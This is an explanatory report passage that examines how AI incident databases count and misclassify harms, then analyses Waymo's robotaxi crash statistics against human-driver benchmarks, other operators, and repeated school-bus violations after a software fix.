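| Main weakness | Slow, and skewed towards prominent stories in English | Duplicates, and general articles counted as incidents |

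The OECD monitor's total is much larger partly because it includes duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot was involved in suicide or self-harm, and found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three separate cases remained.

Entries also differ widely in how many harmful events they cover. A similar search of the AI Incident Database found 12 entries for 2025. Six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were broad accounts of the problem. One of the broad accounts relied on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate the number of harmful events behind the entries. The estimated total rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025, almost entirely because of two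 of the broad accounts.

A language model also sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by cause and type of risk. According to the database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the model makes some mistakes, and it stores a short justification for each decision so that people can trace these errors.

### How much of the record is malfunction?

Many entries do not describe a reliability failure. When a fraudster clones a voice to fake a kidnapping, the software has done what its user wanted. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted 296 incidents that involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and only 75 that involved autonomous vehicles, among about 1,200 that the AI Incident Database held in October 2025.

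The latest additions have a similar mix. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 entries that the database added from May to July 2026 into ten themes, which fall roughly into three groups:

| Theme | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly misuse: scams (27), political influence (25), sexual imagery (12), other fake media and privacy (12) | 76 | 51% |
| Mostly malfunction: errors in legal and other formal records (19), vehicles, robots and other physical systems (18) | 37 | 25% |
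| Mixed: chatbots and violence or self-harm (11), agents and cybersecurity (11), public authorities (8), employment and pricing (5) | 35 | 24% |

The split is approximate. The political group includes two malfunctions, in which chatbots wrongly dismissed genuine footage. A false citation usually ends up in a court filing because a language model invented it and a lawyer did not check it.

Trained coders also disagree about causes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, 86% of them from the OECD's monitor. The researchers linked harm more often to misuse, weak governance and the setting in which people used a system than to defects in the model. Before the coders discussed their differences, their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers consider enough only for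 tentative conclusions.

Incidents can be hard to classify by cause. At a high school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure, although they considered the error itself ordinary. The consequences were serious because nobody confirmed the alert before armed officers responded, so another coder could reasonably have blamed the school's procedure.

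### Why rising totals are hard to interpret

Both databases are growing quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The annual figure was below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor recorded its highest count, 435 incidents, in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326.

These totals keep changing because editors add old events. At least 47 of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 describe events from before 2026, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. The 2025 total will therefore probably rise further. The 2024 total has had an extra year to grow, so the true increase between the two years could be larger than 55%.

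Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. After reading about fake videos in Kosovo's election, Atherton searched local coverage for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new entries come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search was still worthwhile, because few people outside Kosovo would otherwise have heard of these cases.

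Some analysts divide the number of incidents by the amount of AI news, which helps show whether incident counts are rising only because AI is getting more attention. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference presentation on the OECD's monitor, reported that this share was stable, while the OECD's website describes it as falling. The share is limited as a measure of safety because news coverage does not track how much people use AI. Extra coverage of product launches, for example, would lower the share even if no product became safer.

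The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news stories from the OECD's incident monitor into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A rising share can show that the press is paying more attention to child safety, for example, but not that children are in more danger.

Readers easily overlook this distinction. Early in 2026, an AI Incident Database blog post described deepfake fraud as a "default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, a Guardian headline attributed a similar conclusion to a "study".

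### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to enter a database. For example, a lender in a country where few people speak English might use a scoring model that wrongly marks down applicants from certain postcodes. Over two years, the lender might reject several thousand people who would have repaid their loans.

1. Detection: someone must notice the harm. Each applicant sees a single rejection and cannot see the pattern. This filter removes slow harms spread over many people.
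2. Attribution: someone must recognise that AI was responsible. An applicant who complains may blame a bank clerk or an old unpaid bill. This removes failures that look like human decisions or bad luck.
3. Recording: a record must exist and survive. The lender replaces the model and deletes the old scores. This removes harms in places where no institution keeps good files.
4. Disclosure: the record must reach somebody willing to report it. An analyst finds a copy of the scores, but the lender fears lawsuits and keeps the analysis private. This removes events that insiders have reason to hide, and some that governments suppress for national security.
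5. Capture: the database must pick up the report. A local newspaper publishes the story, but no contributor reads the language. This removes events in remote places and those that only small outlets cover.
6. Scope: the report must fit the database's definition. An editor finally reads the story but finds a general account of unfair lending with no clear evidence that the lender used AI. This removes broad patterns and doubtful cases.

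A fatal robotaxi crash in San Francisco would easily pass all six filters. Police would attend, it would be obvious that the vehicle was driving itself, its sensors would have recorded the crash, and English-language reporters would arrive within the hour.

Differences at each filter multiply. If half of all harms like the lender's passed each of the six filters, compared with 95% of harms like the robotaxi crash, about 1.6% of the lending harms (0.5⁶) and 74% of the crashes (0.95⁶) would enter the database. If the two kinds of harm were equally common, the database would contain about 47 crashes for every lending case.

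The filters distort comparisons between kinds of harm. They also distort trends over time because they change, for example when reporters become more interested in chatbots or an editor spends a month on Kosovo.

### Testing the database against compulsory reports

California offers a rare chance to check a press-based database against a more complete record. Companies testing autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days, whether or not a journalist hears of it. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports, month by month, with the vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database.

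The comparison covered 85 months, according to the paper, although the dates it gives (January 2019 to February 2025) span only 74. The database had zero to four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Because the press can take time to report a crash, the researchers also shifted the database's series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, at a delay of two months, was 0.20, which is within the range chance could produce.

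The researchers then classified every month in each series by phase of risk, an idea from public health. The six phases include "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", in which incidents continue but are fewer and less severe. They assigned each phase using a fixed rule based on that month's count and whether the trend was upward.

The two series had the same phase in 15.3% of months, or 13 of the 85. Chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. A statistic called kappa expresses agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

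- kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.06.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The database's counts were therefore almost useless for identifying the phase that the state's reports indicated.

This result is partly due to how little data the database had. It had no vehicle incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so the rule assigned those months the phase "no evidenced occurrence". The state's series was never in that phase, so the two series could not agree in those months. In the other 39 months, they agreed 33% of the time, compared with about 21% by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.15, which is better but still poor.

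Small counts also limit how high the correlation could have been. Suppose the state records an average of nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and every collision has the same one-in-fifteen chance of entering the database. The database would then be a perfectly fair sample, with an average of 0.6 incidents a month. Its expected count would vary from month to month with a standard deviation of 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33, but luck would add variation of about 0.75. The correlation would be:

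- 0.33 ÷ √(0.33² + 0.75²) ≈ 0.4.

On these assumptions, even an unbiased database would score only about 0.4. The result of 0.12 is lower, but sparse data, rather than biased reporting, may explain much of the gap between 0.12 and a perfect score of 1.

The two series also covered somewhat different incidents. The database included crashes outside California and incidents involving Teslas under human supervision. And because the state counts every minor bump, even a database that caught every serious crash and ignored the rest could have had a low correlation with the state's counts. The test therefore shows that the database's monthly vehicle counts are not a sound basis for judging whether the risk is rising or falling, but it does not show that the database misses serious crashes or that its entries are wrong.

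Press coverage can give a misleading picture of how often incidents happen. In October 2023, Cruise, then one of the largest robotaxi companies, suspended its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in California's records fell almost to zero. The AI Incident Database, which draws largely on press reports, recorded more vehicle incidents over the following six months, though the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

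The database is no better as a guide to severity. Abraham and colleagues used one of its existing ratings, which was designed to measure effects on national security and is therefore a poor measure of injuries. It classed 33 of the 75 vehicle incidents as negligible, 39 as minor, three as substantial and none as severe, even though the incidents included fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018.

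Reading the entries was more informative than counting them. Abraham and colleagues could identify from the reports alone when Waymo and Cruise began operating in California and when Cruise stopped, although this was not a blind test because they already knew the history. They argue that expert panels should judge risk by combining such reports with their knowledge of the industry.

### Separating harm from exposure

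Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for estimating whether each use of AI is becoming more or less harmful:

1. Write a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which events count and over what period.
2. Estimate the harm and the exposure in two periods. Use direct measurements if they exist, then combinations of partial sources, then expert judgement. Abstain if the plausible range is wider than a hundredfold.
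3. Compare how fast the two have grown. If harm has doubled while exposure has tripled, the harm per use has fallen by a third.
4. Classify the result. A risk is "escalating" if use and harm per use are both rising, and "mitigating" if use is rising but each use does less harm. It is "concentrating" if use is falling but each use does more harm, and "receding" if both are falling.

They apply the method to driverless vehicles on US public roads, using the compulsory crash reports to NHTSA instead of press stories:

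| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Estimated miles | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Reports per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 (5.4 in the paper) | × 0.58 |

Crash reports nearly doubled, but miles more than tripled, so the rate fell by about 42%. Mengesha and colleagues classify the risk as mitigating.

The mileage is the weak part of this calculation, because no public source gives it for either year. An industry association estimated that driverless vehicles had covered 70 million miles in total by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. For 2024, the researchers drew straight lines between such estimates. For 2025 they had to extrapolate:

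1. Waymo announced totals of 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. A straight line between them gives about 170 million by the end of 2025.
2. Waymo accounted for 49% of the industry's miles by one estimate, and for 68% of its crash reports. The researchers averaged the two to get Waymo's share of miles, about 58%.
3. Dividing 170 million by that share gives an industry total of roughly 300 million miles.
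4. Subtracting the miles driven before 2025 leaves 187 million for the year.

The second step is partly circular. Waymo's share of crashes equals its share of miles only if its cars crash as often per mile as the rest of the industry's, and crash rates are what the calculation is meant to find. The choice of share changes the result considerably. With a share of 49%, the industry would have driven about 234 million miles in 2025, at 4.4 reports per million miles, compared with about 137 million miles and 7.5 reports per million with a share of 68%.

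The rate falls either way. It would have stayed at 9.4 only if the whole industry had driven about 108 million miles in 2025, and the same sources suggest that Waymo alone drove roughly 100 million between May and December. It is therefore much more certain that the rate fell than by how much.

NHTSA's looser reporting rules, which took effect in June 2025, could also have lowered the count. At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 reports. The new rules would have had to remove about 740 of them to explain the entire fall. That seems unlikely but is worth checking. Some crashes also appear more than once because several companies reported them.

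Mengesha and colleagues put the probability of "mitigating" at 91%. This assumes that the true mileage for each year was very likely within a factor of 1.5 of their estimate, and the true number of crashes within a factor of 1.1. They chose these margins by judgement, so the 91% is less precise than it looks.

Their estimate for chatbots has even weaker support. They estimated that conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm grew from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. On these figures, the share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%, while their number rose by about two thirds. But the calculation applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers,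 and the researchers gave "mitigating" a probability of only 59%.

The method works less well for deliberate misuse. Criminals do not publish how many scams they attempt, and most failures go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or in deepfake scams. Deliberate misuse accounts for roughly half of the AI Incident Database's recent entries, so it may not be possible to calculate a reliable rate for them.

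### What the databases are good for

A single well-documented entry is enough to prove that a type of failure can happen, so developers can no longer dismiss the risk as hypothetical. An engineer can turn the case into a test, and an operator can ask a supplier whether its product would fail the same way.

Several entries read together can reveal a weakness that different companies' products share. On March 22, 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly crashed into a glass bus shelter in Chicago after failing to detect the glass. Two days later, a robot from a competitor, Coco, reportedly hit another bus shelter in the city. Two crashes are too few to calculate a rate, but they give every maker of delivery robots a good reason to test its sensors on glass. Courts and reporters have also found invented quotations or citations in legal documents prepared with ChatGPT, Claude and Westlaw's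 CoCounsel, a specialist legal product, so a law firm that changes supplier will still need to check every citation.

The confirmed cases in a database also set a minimum for how often a harm has occurred, even if other cases went unrecorded. This minimum is most useful for rare and conspicuous events, such as deaths involving robots, which reporters are likely to cover. For common harms it is too low to be useful, and surveys or companies' own data are better.

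## How often do driverless cars crash, and how badly?

Driverless taxis have the best public record of any automated deployment. US operators must report their crashes, and one of them, Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo, also publishes its mileage. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

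| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo rounds its rates so heavily that 0.01 serious crashes per million miles could mean two, three or four crashes. The count follows from two other figures the company gives, 55 fewer serious crashes than expected and 94.82% fewer:

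- expected crashes = 55 ÷ 0.9482 = 58
- actual crashes = 58 − 55 = 3.

The same method gives the other counts in the table.

### How firm is the count of three?

The exact 95% Poisson interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing both ends by 58 gives 1% and 15%, so the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99%. The human rate adds little uncertainty because it is based on billions of miles. For crashes with any injury, the interval around 183 is about 157 to 212, which gives a reduction of between 79% and 85%.

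The interval accounts for chance variation but not for uncertainty about which crashes belong in the count. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police rated someone's injury as incapacitating or fatal. If Waymo cannot get the police report in time, it marks the crash "unknown" and leaves it out.

At least five crashes up to June 2026 look like candidates. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, found two before 2025 in which Waymo had reported a serious injury. Two crashes in 2025 were fatal. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, seriously injuring the SUV's driver, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The police may have graded some of these injuries as less serious.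 If all five crashes counted, the reduction would be 91%, with an interval from 80% to 97%.

The count of serious crashes has also not risen since December 2025. Waymo's figures through that month, which cover 171 million miles, imply three against 38 expected. Over the next 100 million miles, the expected number rose by 20. The lack of new crashes is not suspicious in itself, because at the earlier rate Waymo would average only 1.6 over that distance and would have none about a fifth of the time.

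Later updates may look less favourable. In July 2026 a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The pedestrian was seriously injured, and Waymo's method rates a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence. The Machine Record also reports that a wrong-way SUV hit a Waymo in Los Angeles in September. Its reports from Atlanta and Phoenix describe speeding cars hitting stationary Waymos in October and November.

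Waymo had passed 220 million miles by the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so it was adding about 17 million a month. At that pace, human drivers covering the same distance as Waymo between July and November would have had about 18 serious crashes. If all four known candidates count as serious crashes, the reduction would still be large, but less than 95%, and there may be other candidates.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

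The expected numbers are estimates, and Waymo calculates them in four steps:

1. It takes police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, keeps only passenger vehicles and removes freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's own rate is of the second kind. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the lower figure would make any fleet look much worse.
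3. It weights the human rate by where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles in a city's centre and twice in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3. For a fleet that does three quarters of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 5.
4. It corrects for injuries that nobody reported. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. Police records therefore contain 68 of every 100, and dividing by 0.68 raises the benchmark by 47%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

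The choice of area matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco accounts for about 550 of the 1,024 injury crashes expected at the human benchmark rates. Without it, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% instead of 82%.

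The weighting cannot account for the time of day, because the mileage estimates are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If this is because robotaxis do more of their driving at night, the benchmark is too low and understates their advantage. But the cars may also perform less well in the dark, and telling these explanations apart would require mileage by hour.

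### Why raw crash reports mislead

Robotaxi companies report bumps that most people would not report to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Such crashes usually leave a dent or a scratch. Waymo says nobody can estimate the equivalent share for human drivers with much certainty.

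Counting trivial crashes can reverse a comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. Between July 2021 and December 2024, driverless Waymos had 372 reported crashes in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers in the same regions had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that Waymos crashed nearly twice as often per mile as human drivers.

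Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the narrative of every crash and asking whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They always counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but generally not those in which a person complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

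Of the 372 crashes, 64 passed, including 39 that the researchers marked "maybe". Those 64 amount to 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate (95% interval: 60% to 75%). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

The human average in this study reflects where people drove. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there instead lowers the reduction only slightly, from 68% to 67%. The results for single cities are less stable. In San Francisco the reduction was 35%, whereas Waymo's own method gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, its largest for any city.

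Much of that disagreement probably comes from comparing Waymo's cars with drivers in different areas. The cars kept roughly to San Francisco, but the IIHS study compared them with drivers across a wider region that includes Oakland. Those drivers had 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is higher, at 6.71 per million miles, even though it counts only injury crashes. Before the correction for unreported injuries, it is about 4.6. Waymo's benchmark is more specific to the streets its cars use, but it relies on more assumptions than the IIHS figure.

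Waymo's injury rate is 55% lower than the human rate even when the comparison uses the figures least favourable to Waymo from both sources. Waymo's rate of 0.67 includes every alleged injury, however slight. The IIHS rate for human drivers, 1.49, covers whole regions and includes only injuries that the police recorded. The two rates cover different periods, though.

### Which crashes the cars avoid

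The reduction is far from uniform. These are the main types of crash with any injury in Waymo's data:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |
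| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% fewer |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Without them, Waymo had 95 injury crashes, 89% fewer than the 855 expected. Waymo had 41% fewer rear-end crashes with an airbag deployment than expected. The reduction in head-on crashes was even smaller, with 9 against 13 expected, but with such small numbers the difference could be chance.

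In most rear-end crashes involving a Waymo, the Waymo is the car in front, as it was in the Phoenix tests. Among two-vehicle crashes, Teoh and colleagues found 13 in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind and two in which a Waymo hit the other vehicle from behind. Waymo's rate of striking another car from behind was 91% below the human rate. Its rate of being struck from behind was 40% below the human rate, though the uncertainty interval just barely includes the possibility of no difference.

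The same imbalance appears across the industry. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the mix of crash types in federal reports from all driverless operators with that in a national sample of human drivers' crashes. Human drivers strike and are struck equally often in rear-end crashes, but driverless cars struck another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. The ratio was similar without Waymo, but the interval was wide (0 to 45 per 100).

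Jang also found that crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, and that the share of single-vehicle crashes was much smaller too. Comparing shares doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every operator, but it doesn't measure how often the cars crash. One type's share can rise only because other types have become rarer, as happened with Waymo's rear-end crashes.

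Both studies depend on descriptions that the operators wrote. Jang used a language model to classify them, and it identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. The operators' wording had skewed the model's classifications. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the points of contact. The three human readers at IIHS may have been less influenced by the wording, but they had little other evidence.

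*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) reviews 78 Waymo reports, filed between August 2025 and March 2026, of crashes that involved an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a light or a stop sign. Only one was a collision in which a moving Waymo hit someone and could plausibly share the blame. In January 2026, a Waymo braked from 17 to 6 mph before hitting a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation.

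Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car onto a San Francisco freeway that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes crashes without contact with the Waymo, because police records on human drivers do not count untouched vehicles either. This treats both groups the same way, but it leaves this kind of harm out of the crash rate.

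### Objections and replies

Quartz reported that critics want more independent evaluations because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo replies that it uses mandatory federal reports, publishes its crash list and mileage data for anyone to check, and follows peer-reviewed methods. The IIHS study partly addresses the concern because its researchers chose which crashes to count and assembled their own human data, but they had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. The difference in injury crash rates would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its mileage more than fivefold.

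Insurance claims offer another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of 25.3 million driverless miles. Other people made nine claims for damaged property and two for injuries, 88% and 92% fewer than for human-driven cars in the same areas. The 92% figure is uncertain because it is based on only two claims. It implies about 25 expected injury claims, and the interval for a count of two is 0.2 to 7.2, so the reduction could be as low as 71%. Liability claims come closer than crash reports to showing who was responsible, because people generally claim against the party they blame.

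Another objection is that the comparison covers only part of the driving that people do. The benchmark excludes freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS regions happened. It also includes little or no snow, and the cars drive only on streets the company has already mapped. Removing freeways from the human figures makes the comparison fairer, but the result applies only to city streets in mild climates. Waymo has begun to use freeways but says it does not yet have enough miles there for a separate comparison.

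A Waymo in a confusing situation can send remote staff a request for more information about its surroundings, so some people question whether it is really driverless. Waymo cites an outside audit that found this arrangement in line with industry practice. Its crash rate is valid whether or not the cars count as driverless, but it measures the software and its human helpers together, as Tesla's figure for supervised driving does. Federal reports do not distinguish remote workers who give advice from those who steer.

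The correction for unreported human crashes is uncertain because it is a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Without it, the human benchmark for any injury would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% below that. The serious-injury comparison does not use the correction, so it understates Waymo's advantage if police miss some serious human crashes.

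Robotaxis also travel empty between customers, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that passed the IIHS test, 31 involved an empty Waymo. In Jang's comparison, 28% of driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 66% of human ones. When the driverless car was occupied, 44% of crashes injured somebody, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo's best reply is that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, the same as crashes with an injury, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

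The average human driver is a low standard because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues say a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a driverless service safe. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober drivers would be useful, but nobody records how many miles sober people drive. The Swiss Re study compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, and Waymo's claims were still 86% lower for property damage and 90% lower for injuries.

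### What can be said about deaths

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was below the national one. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

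Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance, but not without a death. At least three fatal crashes have involved its driverless cars:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A Tesla reportedly travelling at 98 mph hit vehicles waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, according to *Waymo Crash Data*, a law firm's summary.
- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a car park, and the collision threw the rider into the path of another car. Waymo's federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives its car's speed as 8 mph.
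- **Dallas, August 2026.** An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw the person into a Waymo, as Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*, reported. The Waymo was in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The San Francisco and Tempe crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles, but the Dallas crash happened later and in a city that the total does not include. Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, but the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 2.7. A fleet with two deaths would need about 580 million miles to pass Kalra and Paddock's test.

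The national figure is hard to compare with Waymo's count because it covers all roads and counts deaths, while Waymo counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. If two human drivers collide and one dies, the national figure rises by one, but Waymo's method would record a fatal crash for each of the two cars.

The IIHS data provide a closer comparison. Human drivers in its four regions had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles away from freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Over Waymo's distance, that rate predicts six. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human one, the chance of two or fewer would be:

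- e⁻⁶ × (1 + 6 + 6²/2) = 0.0025 × 25 ≈ 6%.

The record therefore favours Waymo but narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. One more fatal crash would have raised the figure to 15%. With no fatal crashes, about 136 million miles would have been enough to meet the standard.

Another vehicle made the first impact in all three crashes. Excluding such crashes would reduce Waymo's count to zero, but a fair comparison would also have to exclude them from the human total. If human drivers started half of the fatal crashes they were involved in, the expected number would fall from six to three, and a driver population with the human rate would still record zero about 5% of the time. The evidence would be about as strong as before.

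Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically reliable one. It instead cites its simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In these, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make a large reduction in deaths plausible, but they depend on the company's own simulations.

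### Tesla, other operators and China

No other American operator publishes enough mileage for a similar calculation. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that it is impossible to know how common crashes are for their vehicles. In China the gap is the other way round, with published mileage but no public crash data:

| Operator | Crashes with an injury, mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 | Driverless mileage |
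|---|---|---|
| Tesla | None reported | Not published in usable form |
| Zoox | 5, some with test staff on board | Not published in usable form |
| May Mobility | 2, one of them with a sleeping safety driver | Not published in usable form |
| Apollo Go (China) | No public data | 118 million miles by February 2026 |

Tesla's zero injury crashes must be weighed against how far its cars drove. Suppose its robotaxis covered 1 million miles in those seven months. By the rule of three, their true injury rate could be as high as 3 per million miles, more than four times Waymo's and not far below the human benchmark. If they covered 10 million miles, the limit would be 0.3, and Tesla would have a better record than Waymo. Tesla had reported two injury crashes in July 2025, just before this period, according to Understanding AI.

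NHTSA's estimate of 1,000 Tesla robotaxis cannot replace mileage, because a robotaxi may drive 200 miles in a day or sit in a depot.

Cruise stopped driverless operation in 2023. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of its reported crashes serious enough for a call to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's cars may have had more serious crashes per mile or fewer trivial ones, and determining which requires mileage data as well as crash reports. The IIHS researchers want federal rules to require every operator to report its miles by month and location, separating driverless miles from supervised ones.

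There is too little data to estimate even roughly how often cars crash at Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu. At Waymo's rate, Apollo Go would have had about 80 injury crashes in 118 million miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove the public's posts about robotaxi crashes and faults. One failure still became public in early April 2026, when Apollo Go's cars stopped across the city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed.

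## When a fault is found and fixed, does it stay fixed?

Waymo's crash rate is an average over every situation its cars encounter, so it can stay low even if the cars repeatedly mishandle one of them. The best-documented example is the stopped school bus. US drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a hinged stop sign) extended, because children may be crossing. Some Waymo cars drove past such buses, both before and after the company installed a software fix.

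### The school bus violations

Most of the dates below come from two federal filings. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened the investigation, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of the fault. The Austin school district's count comes from its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025).

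| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new method of predicting what other road users will do. Most of the fleet has it by mid-September. |
| September 22 | A Waymo slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on while the stop arm is still out. Waymo later calls this the first known case. On the same date, a Waymo in Atlanta drives around a stopped bus near children who are getting off. |
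| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report on the Atlanta case. |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its next scheduled release. |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix in stages. |
| November 20 | Austin's school district reports 19 violations since the school year began, five of them after a letter of November 5 in which Waymo said updates were in place. |
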